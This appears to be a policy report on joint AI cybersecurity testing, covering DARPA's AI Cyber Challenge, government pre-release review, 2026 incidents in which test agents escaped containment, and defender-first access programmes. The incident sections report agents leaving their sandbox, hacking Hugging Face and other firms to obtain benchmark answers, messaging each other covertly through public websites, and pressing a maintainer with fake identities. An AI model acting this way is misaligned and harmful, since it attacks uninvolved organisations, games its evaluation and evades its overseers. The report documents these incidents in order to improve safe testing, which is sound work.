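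Testing the whole stack is also difficult because no single participant has all the access it needs. Suppose a model finds a flaw in the hospital's image library. The supplier can check whether the booking site ever sends a patient's photograph through the faulty code, but it doesn't have the unreleased model. The model's developer can't see the booking site. Neither can make the maintainers accept a patch, and nobody should attack the live site without the hospital's permission.

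### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. The contest tested whether software could find and patch flaws in real open-source code with no human help. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported it, and OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, advised the organisers. Forty-two teams entered. Seven won $2 million each at the semifinal in August 2024 and went on to the final (DARPA, 2024). To accept the prize money, teams had to release their systems as open source (Openwall, 2024).

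In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the final from the teams' code, the organisers' database and discussions with those involved. The systems ran for about 143 hours, during which their makers could not intervene. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers took 24 open-source projects, including curl, Log4j and several health-care programs, and hid 63 flaws in copies of the code. They modelled most of the flaws on old ones but wrote them by hand, so that language models could not rely on memorised answers. Eight of the tasks contained no planted flaw and tested only whether the systems would find real ones.

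The tasks imitated the work of maintaining a software project. The systems searched all of the code when a new version came out, and searched each proposed change along with the code around it. They also judged whether warnings from scanning tools were true. An input that proved a flaw earned up to 2 points, a patch up to 6, and a correct verdict on a warning up to 1. A system could gain up to 7 more by linking the proof, patch and warning for the same flaw, but lost points for linking them wrongly. Late answers earned half as much as immediate ones. A system with half its submissions wrong lost 6% of its score on that task.

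In the semifinal, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw that it had proved itself, which penalised systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. The organisers changed this rule for the final, where they tested each patch against the proofs from all seven teams. This also made it harder for a patch to pass by blocking a single input.

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The semifinal figures were 37% and 25%. A patch took 45 minutes on average. A flaw counted if any of the seven found it, so a project that ran only one of the systems would probably find fewer.

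Team Atlanta won $4 million with 392.8 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. Much of its lead came from its system continuing to run after the other two stopped working partway through the week. Theori was slightly ahead of Trail of Bits before losing 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions. Zhang and colleagues later found that an ordinary fuzzer could find 34 of the 63 flaws, and that a standard coding agent could correctly patch 33 if given the proof. They concluded that a system that reliably did the basics would have finished in the top three. But the contest tested more than reliability, because the teams found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, mostly with the help of language models.

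The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted, though the published counts differ. CyberScoop reported that DARPA announced 18 on the day of the results, along with 11 patches, all for Java programs. Zhang and colleagues count 25, with 12 patched. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, gives 27. Outside engineers reproduced all 27 before anyone reported them to maintainers. The later counts probably reflect longer checking and different ways of merging duplicates. Not all 27 were useful to the projects. Some did not qualify as security flaws under a project's own rules, the maintainers had already fixed others, and Google's OSS-Fuzz had found one before the contest's systems did.

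DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with bug bounties, which can run to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison makes the systems look too cheap. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that $152 is the cost per success, and that a success could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a warning or a set of links between them. Several teams could also succeed on the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in all on computing and models, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. That figure is too high for one system working alone, because seven teams were repeating each other's work. The running cost of a useful fix probably lies between these two figures, neither of which includes the two years of engineering.

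Four teams released their systems on the day of the results, and DARPA promised that the other three would follow. It also offered $1.4 million to teams that got their technology into software for critical infrastructure. Many of the systems were hard to use outside the contest because they depended on its infrastructure. Team Atlanta's follow-up project, OSS-CRS, lets different systems run on an ordinary computer or in the cloud, and OpenSSF adopted it in April 2026. Woeste reports that another finalist, FuzzingBrain, has since found 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of them and patched 36.

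Wrong patches remain a serious weakness. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found that 20–40% were wrong even though they had passed every automatic check. In the AIxCC final, accuracy ranged from 23% for FuzzingBrain to 84% for Team Atlanta, excluding teams that submitted few patches. Some wrong patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause. Others changed the program's behavior in ways its tests didn't cover, which only someone who knows the program would notice.

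The contest brought together governments, AI developers and open-source specialists. However, it used models that were already available, and it tested copies of open-source projects rather than the systems of a company that depends on them.

### Government tests before release

AISI in the UK and CAISI in the US test AI models before public release. Developers can give them much more access than an ordinary user has. In 2025 OpenAI let AISI use unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with the safeguards removed and internal policy documents, though that work was mainly about biological misuse. Anthropic gave both governments access to its models at several stages of development. Government testers then found such a serious way around its safeguards that the company rebuilt them instead of just fixing that flaw.

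These arrangements are based on agreements, not law. By June 2026, more developers, including xAI, had agreed to give CAISI access to their models, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier US agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covered major new models before and after release, but did not provide for publishing test results.

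AISI publishes detailed results, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra in December. US practice is less clear. In June, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that officials had told CAISI, the US testing body, to stop publishing reports on leading models. CAISI still published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI on July 23. That was a week after the model's launch, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and four days before its parameters were due to become public. So two governments can test a model together quickly, at least when the model comes from a third country.

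### Rehearsals and plans

Joint work can also mean practising how to respond to an attack. In 2024 the US cyber agency CISA held what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents, in which participants talked through their response to an imagined emergency. More than 50 specialists met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Virginia. They came from OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business and other companies, and from agencies including the FBI and the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency. They worked out who would share what with whom during an incident involving an AI-enabled system. CISA planned to use the lessons in a written guide to handling such incidents. Nobody looked for a flaw or tested a model, so the exercise gives no evidence of how well AI attacks or defends. But organisations that have already agreed whom to call will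 lose less time when a joint test finds something urgent.

The UK has announced a more ambitious scheme, a national defence system called Cyber Shield. Teams of AI agents would continuously play attackers ("red") and defenders ("blue"), with industry and universities taking part and a focus on critical infrastructure. CPO Magazine's *New White House AI Platform to Foster Public-Private Coordination on Security Vulnerabilities* describes the announcement as a blueprint with no specific budget or timeline. If the government builds it, Cyber Shield could provide repeated attack and defence on systems that resemble those in use, which DARPA's contest lacked.

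### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The US has gone furthest in writing down how a government and AI developers should test together. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its third section gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up two things (Federal Register, 2026).

One is a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. Officials use it to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. The order doesn't specify the threshold.

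The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If so, it can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect confidentiality and trade secrets. The developer and the government can then jointly choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If the partners were due to get a model on October 1, the government could have it from September 1, and the public might not get it until November or later.

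Section 3 also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. It doesn't require developers to fix what the testers find. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they don't have to publish them. The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

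### How the order has worked so far

US officials were reviewing AI models before the White House had a framework for evaluating them. In June, the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and worked with the company on security before the models returned. It also worked with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched in July, and Google gave the government early access to a security model, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

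The White House said on August 3 that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies but did not publish it.

Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, and that it defines neither term clearly. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and its own employees would have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, adds that officials asked for models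 as close to launch as possible. Testing a nearly finished model shows what users will get, but leaves the developer less time to change it.

Excluding open-weight models leaves a large gap, because some are as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The exclusion is understandable, since a foreign developer is unlikely to give its model to the NSA, but the US government will have to test such models some other way.

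The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued several agencies under the freedom of information law to see the framework, Hale (2026) reported in September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides also agreed on releasing documents, but in early November The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House's cyber office had declined to produce the key ones.

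The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme voluntary "in name only". The text of the order contradicts this, but a developer that has just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market has a strong reason to take part.

### A joint test, step by step

The following test is a hypothetical composite with invented numbers, but most of its steps follow publicly documented practice. It involves an AI developer with an unreleased model, a government testing institute, the hospital's supplier and the two volunteers who maintain the image library.

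The developer, the institute and the maintainers begin with a written agreement. The model will work on a copy of the library, on machines cut off from the internet, because models in earlier tests have reached real systems. The maintainers list what they do and don't count as a security flaw, which would have saved some of the checking after DARPA's contest. The developer and the institute pay an outside security firm to check findings, and pay the maintainers for their hours. Everyone agrees to keep real flaws secret for no more than 90 days.

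Next, the institute plants 20 new flaws in the copy and hides the list from the developer. It also fixes the model's budget and the scoring rules before the run, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result.

The model submits 30 reports. Eighteen describe planted flaws, but two of those are duplicates, so the model has found 16 of the flaws the institute planted, or 80%. Five more reports are false alarms. The other seven describe possible flaws that nobody planted. Of these, the security firm can't reproduce two, three are either outside the maintainers' list or already fixed, and two are real and new.

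For the repair task, the institute gives the model proofs of all 20 planted flaws, including the four it missed, so that poor searching doesn't lower its repair score. Fifteen of the model's patches stop the proofs from working and pass the library's tests. The security firm then reads those 15 and rejects four, including one that blocks the crash but leaves the cause in place, so the repair score falls from 75% to 55%. Without this review, the developer could have published the higher score in good faith. The institute also checks the logs for cheating, such as a search for the scoring program.

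The maintainers receive private reports of only the two real flaws, each with a proof and a draft patch. They accept one patch, rewrite the other and request CVE numbers. Before the release, the supplier installs the corrected library on a test copy of the booking site and finds that old referral letters no longer display. The maintainers fix this on day 38 and release the new version on day 45.

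The institute publishes the rules, the budget, the model version and all the scores, including the failures. The developer may point out errors and trade secrets but can't block a score. The institute publishes details of the two real flaws 30 days after the patch, without working exploits. It keeps the planted flaws private so it can use them to test another model.

### Secrecy, unpaid work and self-grading

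Secrecy draws the most criticism in the US. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling", Forlini reports, and argued that a country can't regulate such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules. Secrecy also favours those given a preview, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that open-source developers were largely left out. Some companies that work with open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Secrecy also causes problems inside the large companies, where most researchers have no security clearance and may not know whether the model they are training is covered.

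Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because publishing them could leak the answers, and a list of the hacking skills that worry the NSA would interest attackers. This reason doesn't apply to the rules. The order classifies the benchmark but, as Axios notes, not the framework. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, that shows developers whether they face a review. That would address most of the criticism with little risk to security, and the administration has not publicly said why it wouldn't work.

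Maintainers have a different complaint, which is that a joint test can give everyone else a result and leave volunteers with more work. The prizes in DARPA's contest, more than $29 million according to DARPA, went to the teams that built the systems. However, the organisers also arranged for outside engineers to check every real finding first, and sent patches with several of them. This worked for 27 findings, but it is much less certain to work at the scale of current models. Anthropic said that Mythos had found 6,202 serious flaws in open-source software within two months of the model's announcement. A draft patch also saves time only if it is right, and a fifth or more of those that pass automatic checks are wrong. Joint tests therefore need a budget for people who can review patches, and they should be no larger than that budget allows.

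The third worry is that developers grade their own models. They decide which model to test, how hard to push it and which results to announce, and they gain when their models seem either powerful or safe. They have to be involved, because they have the models and know best how to get good performance from them. The remedy is for the developer to run the model while someone else keeps the answers and publishes the score. Government testers can fill that second role only while developers keep giving them access.

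Outsiders also need to be able to check that testers are independent. Several of the researchers who analysed DARPA's contest work at Georgia Tech, which supplied part of the winning team, and another works at a competing company. Their praise of the winner therefore calls for some caution, though they had good access and plan to release their data. DARPA first announced that its final contained 70 planted flaws and later corrected this to 63, which raised the discovery rate from 77% to 86%. Outsiders could not catch a similar error in the NSA's benchmark, because it is classified.

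## How have such tests gone wrong, and how can they be run safely?

Between April and July 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems and tried to deceive a real software maintainer during tests of their hacking ability run by AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Anthropic believed its tests were offline, but some were not. OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment meant to contain them.

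### AISI's open connection

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models, carried out to compare a new cyber range with an older one. The developers' misuse filters were switched off, and the agents had live internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. In 10 runs, the agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and used invented identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but concluded that in several cases human vigilance had prevented it, rather than a reliable technical barrier.

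Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). However, the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so a single bad run could lead to others.

Agents went outside the scope of the test, which AISI had not enforced by technical means, but none broke out of its sandbox, the sealed-off computer environment in which it worked. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. But Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* reports that, according to OpenAI, both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions used the internet in ways the prompt forbade. If so, clear instructions would not have been enough. Mistakes in some prompts also led agents to conclude that they could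 solve the task only by going outside the test's scope, though in other runs agents went outside it with correct instructions.

The behaviour began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and staff ended all the runs within about an hour. AISI told GitHub, the platform that hosts the project, and helped remove what the agents had left there. It now requires a reason for giving any test internet access and is building monitoring that can block actions during a test. The security expert Bruce Schneier approved of these lessons in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AISI sells no models and largely blames its own choices in its report, which counts against some commentators' suspicion that the incident was a stunt to make the models look powerful.

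### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 past flaws, on several models with reduced safeguards. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents escaped through an internal service for installing software, which had its own internet connection. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the benchmark's answers. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

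Between July 11 and 13, the agents gained access to parts of Hugging Face's live systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, as Modal's technology chief confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). By July 19 they controlled one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

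The agents cooperated by leaving one another messages in the software service. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most agents had already cheated to get the secret string they needed. Many kept attacking because they had read that the scoring program would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the later attacks could not have raised their scores. Heldt and colleagues treat the episode as evidence of offensive ability as well as a failure of containment.

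Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes how AI-assisted monitoring flagged it and AI agents then helped staff reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, after an internal alert, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and told Hugging Face the same day.

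OpenAI had missed several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission. On June 27, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. The agents' activity crashed the software service on July 4. OpenAI closed the known holes and resumed the tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet a day later. The leaders handling the response had not understood that the agents were working together.

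After the July 19 alert, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, shut down the research model and removed the software service from its test environment. It also promised stricter isolation and more computing power for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. In a September 2 letter, US Representative Casar's office (2026) called OpenAI's answers insufficient because the company had not released its logs.

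### Anthropic's unnoticed connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, models had broken into the systems of a total of three organisations. All six runs were capture-the-flag tasks in environments supplied by Irregular. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left an internet connection open.

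In one task, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another task, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran the package before the registry removed it about an hour later. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used what it collected there to get further into the company's systems.

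Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken into one company. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic about this, but three uncontrolled cases are not enough to show a trend.

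Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A failure this rare will still recur if developers test on this scale, and the affected companies may not notice. Anthropic had reached two of them by July 30, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest case. On the day the review began, Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests, and it promised continuous monitoring and stricter checks on suppliers. Country News also reports that a separate configuration mistake by Irregular had affected OpenAI's agents.

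### What came out later

More cases emerged in September. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about agents using the wiki as a message board. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) then identified more than ten other websites that agents had used to communicate, though the agents had not hacked them.

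On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also taken public information from the US Census Bureau and two Securities and Exchange Commission websites. It found no use of accounts or private data at the commission (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). The same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried a simple hack on a Department of Education website and failed. The department found no effect on its systems. Transluce also found unwanted activity on other federal and state websites, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

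These cases are much milder than the attack on Hugging Face, since reading a public web page is not a break-in, but they show that developers may not know which websites their agents have visited. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that, according to OpenAI, the industry has no clear standard for disclosing such behaviour when it falls short of a conventional security breach. The company said it was developing one.

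### Realism against safety

Testing a model without internet access may understate what a criminal could do with it, because the model is much less able to look things up, download tools or try unexpected routes, as a real attacker would. Safeguards can also make a test understate the danger. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and tools. This benefits ChatGPT's users, but a test under those conditions would not show what someone could do with the bare model.

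Making tests more realistic also makes mistakes more dangerous. Cyber ranges contain convincing company names and documents, so a model that comes across a real company has little reason to doubt that it is part of the exercise. In Anthropic's tests, incorrectly telling the model that it had no internet access made this problem worse.

Testers can keep some of the realism without an open internet connection. They can copy the tools and web pages that a task needs into the sandbox, or allow connections only to a short list of addresses. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges. Some realism is still lost, since nobody can predict every page an attacker might want. For most tests that is acceptable, because the tester can report the limitation, while an open connection could let an agent attack the systems of people who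 never agreed to the risk.

### Rules for a safer test

The hospital's supplier could apply the lessons of these incidents to a test on a copy of its booking site. It would first cut the copy off from the internet and the supplier's own network, then try every possible way out before letting a model in. It would also keep test runs separate, because agents at AISI and OpenAI used what other agents had left behind. OpenAI now recommends several independent barriers for each purpose, so that one unknown flaw or wrong setting doesn't open the whole environment.

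The hospital in the test and its staff, suppliers and web addresses should all be invented, and someone has to check that none of the names belongs to a real organisation. The prompt should list the systems the model may attack and say truthfully whether it can reach anything else. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution and offer the model an acceptable way to give up. The 198 unsolved tasks in OpenAI's test show why it matters to check that tasks are solvable, and AISI is adding such checks.

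A person or program then has to watch the run as it happens. Reading a model's written reasoning can help, since OpenAI's agents sometimes wrote that an attack was probably unauthorised before carrying it out. But this may work less well on newer models. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) pointed out in a letter to OpenAI that the company had described GPT-6 Astra as "less monitorable". Testers also need to monitor the network, because that doesn't depend on what a model writes.

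Whoever is watching also needs the authority to stop a run without asking anyone. The supplier could set a rule in advance, for example that any attempt to reach an address outside the test stops all runs until someone has explained what happened. Under such a rule, OpenAI's alert of June 27 would have stopped the test two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Finally, testers should plan how to tell anyone an escaped agent might have affected. They should keep complete logs, know whom to call at the platforms their agents could reach, and warn people before they finish investigating. Anthropic identified its incidents on July 24 and notified the organisations on July 27, but was still trying to reach one of them on July 30. An early warning lets a company change its passwords and look for damage, even if the tester isn't yet sure what the agent did.

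### Who is liable?

Nobody can sue or prosecute an AI agent, so liability falls on the people and organisations behind the test. Criminal laws against hacking, including those of the US and UK, generally apply only to someone who knowingly gained access without permission, so they are hard to apply to a developer who believed its test was sealed. A civil claim for negligence is more promising, because the victim has to show only that the tester failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a loss.

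The incident reports would matter in such a case, since a lawyer for the victim could point to OpenAI's decision not to stop the run in June. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but that is a way to learn from failures and doesn't determine how it and Irregular would divide the costs. Their contract could settle that and specify who must check the network. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* argues that the two companies' disclosures don't establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. A tester who repeats these mistakes will therefore find it harder to call the result unforeseeable. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a lawsuit connected with Hugging Face, so courts may have to address some of these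 questions.

### The European inquiries

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. It has asked leading developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

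Bloomberg's sources said the Commission may open formal proceedings in December or January and could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. As of December 6, the Commission had publicly confirmed only that it was assessing both companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The companies' best defence may be the Act's exemption for research. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, or to models developed and used solely for scientific research. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents, because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

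The exemption for work before release doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the law is unclear about what counts as such testing. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, which discusses medical AI, calls the boundary between laboratory research and real-world deployment blurred. OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that they never meant to test on the real internet. The exemption seems most likely to apply to OpenAI's research model, which the company did not intend to release, and less likely to apply to any model already on sale when its developer tested it.

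Under a broad exemption, the Act would not apply when new models run without their usual safeguards, which may be when the risk to outsiders is greatest. A narrow exemption could discourage the kind of search that uncovered these cases, because developers have less reason to look for incidents if they expect to be fined for them. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing old records that no regulator had asked for.

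## Should defenders get the most capable models first?

A few months of exclusive access to a new model probably lets defenders prevent some attacks, provided they can patch the flaws they find before attackers gain similar capabilities. The benefit is smaller for organisations that install patches slowly, and it goes first to those the developer chooses. Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered such access since the spring of 2026, on different terms.

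The case for defensive access rests on four premises:

1. Attackers will have equally capable models before long, whatever any one developer does.
2. Defenders who search first can remove flaws that attackers would otherwise have used.
3. Until then, vetting keeps most attackers away from the model.
4. The attacks this prevents matter more than the harm of giving some people better tools than others.

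The argument for giving defenders the most capable models first is strongest when attackers will catch up soon, but not before defenders have had time to patch. Defenders would get no head start if attackers already had equal models, and they would not need to hurry if attackers were never going to catch up.

### Choosing how much access to give

Differential access means controlling who can use an AI system's hacking skills, and how freely, so that defenders gain more than attackers do. For low-risk skills, a developer can promote access by publishing a model or paying for defenders to use it. For riskier skills, it can manage access by checking who its users are and unlocking more for people with a legitimate need. Most restrictively, it can deny access by default and admit only a few defenders after close examination. Promotion also reaches attackers, managed access takes a lot of checking,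 and denial leaves most defenders without the tool.

The right choice also depends on the defender. A company that makes an operating system has security staff who can handle a powerful model, and one of its patches can protect millions of people. A hospital is vital to its patients, but it may have nobody who could run such a model or keep the account secure. It would probably gain more from a vetted security company running the model on its behalf than from having access itself. A government could offer the same service without handing the model to anyone.

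### Project Glasswing and what followed

Anthropic began close to the restrictive end. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access and could use the model to search their own systems and open-source code for vulnerabilities.

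Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. Partners agreed to share what they learned "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

On June 2, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The new group included power, water, health care and communications, which the first had largely lacked, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each organisation had to meet security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Hale (2026) reports in *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*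 that the telecoms company was the first British firm to join publicly.

On June 9, nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic released two Mythos-class models: Mythos 5 for approved users and Fable 5, with safeguards, for everyone else (Poireault (2026), *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*). In August the company added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its code-scanning product, and started a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

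In October, Glasswing's members moved into the Specialized Access tier of a larger scheme. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers that security teams can apply for, all of which include the company's most capable models. The newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, is available only to organisations vetted through such programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

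### Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI released its models to the public but restricted what the public versions would do. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme relaxes these safeguards for users whose identity it has verified. In April the programme grew to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, who could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer security tasks (Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*).

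By May the programme had three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out:

| Level | Who gets it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | General work, with standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Reviewing code, sorting flaw reports, analysing malware, checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, after stronger checks | Authorised attacks on the user's own or a client's systems |

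Even with Trusted Access, the safeguards still block tasks such as stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. Individual users of the most permissive models had to turn on stronger account protection from June 1, because a stolen login would give a criminal the same permissions. The first GPT-5.5-Cyber preview mainly refused fewer requests than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable.

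On May 11, OpenAI launched Daybreak, which combines its models with a security agent and a network of partners. The first partners included Cloudflare, Cisco and Oracle, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. In June, OpenAI began letting security vendors build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into their own products, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported. This could help the hospital if it already buys its security from one of those vendors. ITPro reported that more than 30 open-source projects, including curl and Python, had joined a related scheme called Patch the Planet.

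Daybreak now has two levels. Blue supports common defensive work with OpenAI's main models, and Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work. By September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, which the company wants defenders to use within six months. It gives priority to defenders with little money, such as water companies, local governments and community banks, starting in the United States. Verified US government bodies pay half price for Blue and the standard rate for Red.

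### A race for one flaw

How much a head start helps depends on how fast both sides find flaws and how long patching takes. The following calculation is an illustration with invented rates. A defender and an attacker search for the same flaw independently. The defender finds it at a constant monthly rate d and the attacker at a constant monthly rate a, so a rate of 0.5 means an average wait of two months. The defender then needs p months to patch it. The probability that the defender closes the flaw in time is:

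d/(d + a) × exp(−a·p)

Suppose a defender finds a given flaw at a rate of d per month and an attacker finds it at a rate of a per month. With d = 0.5 and a = 0.1, the probability that the defender finds the flaw first and the attacker still hasn't found it one month later (p = 1) is about 0.75. If a new model raises the attacker's rate to 0.5 and the defender's rate stays the same, that probability falls to about 0.30.

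A better model can hurt defenders if both sides get it at the same time. If both sides' search rates rise from 0.1 to 0.5, the probability that the defender closes the flaw in time falls from 0.45 to 0.30. Each side is still equally likely to find the flaw first, but patching still takes a month, and a faster attacker is more likely to find the flaw during that month.

Now suppose that the defender gets the new model six months early. The defender searches at 0.5 throughout, while the attacker searches at 0.1 for six months and at 0.5 afterwards. Write a₀ for the attacker's slow rate, a₁ for the fast one and H for the length of the head start. When H is at least p, the probability becomes:

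d/(d + a₀) × exp(−a₀p) × [1 − exp(−(d + a₀)(H − p))] + d/(d + a₁) × exp(−d(H − p) − a₀H)

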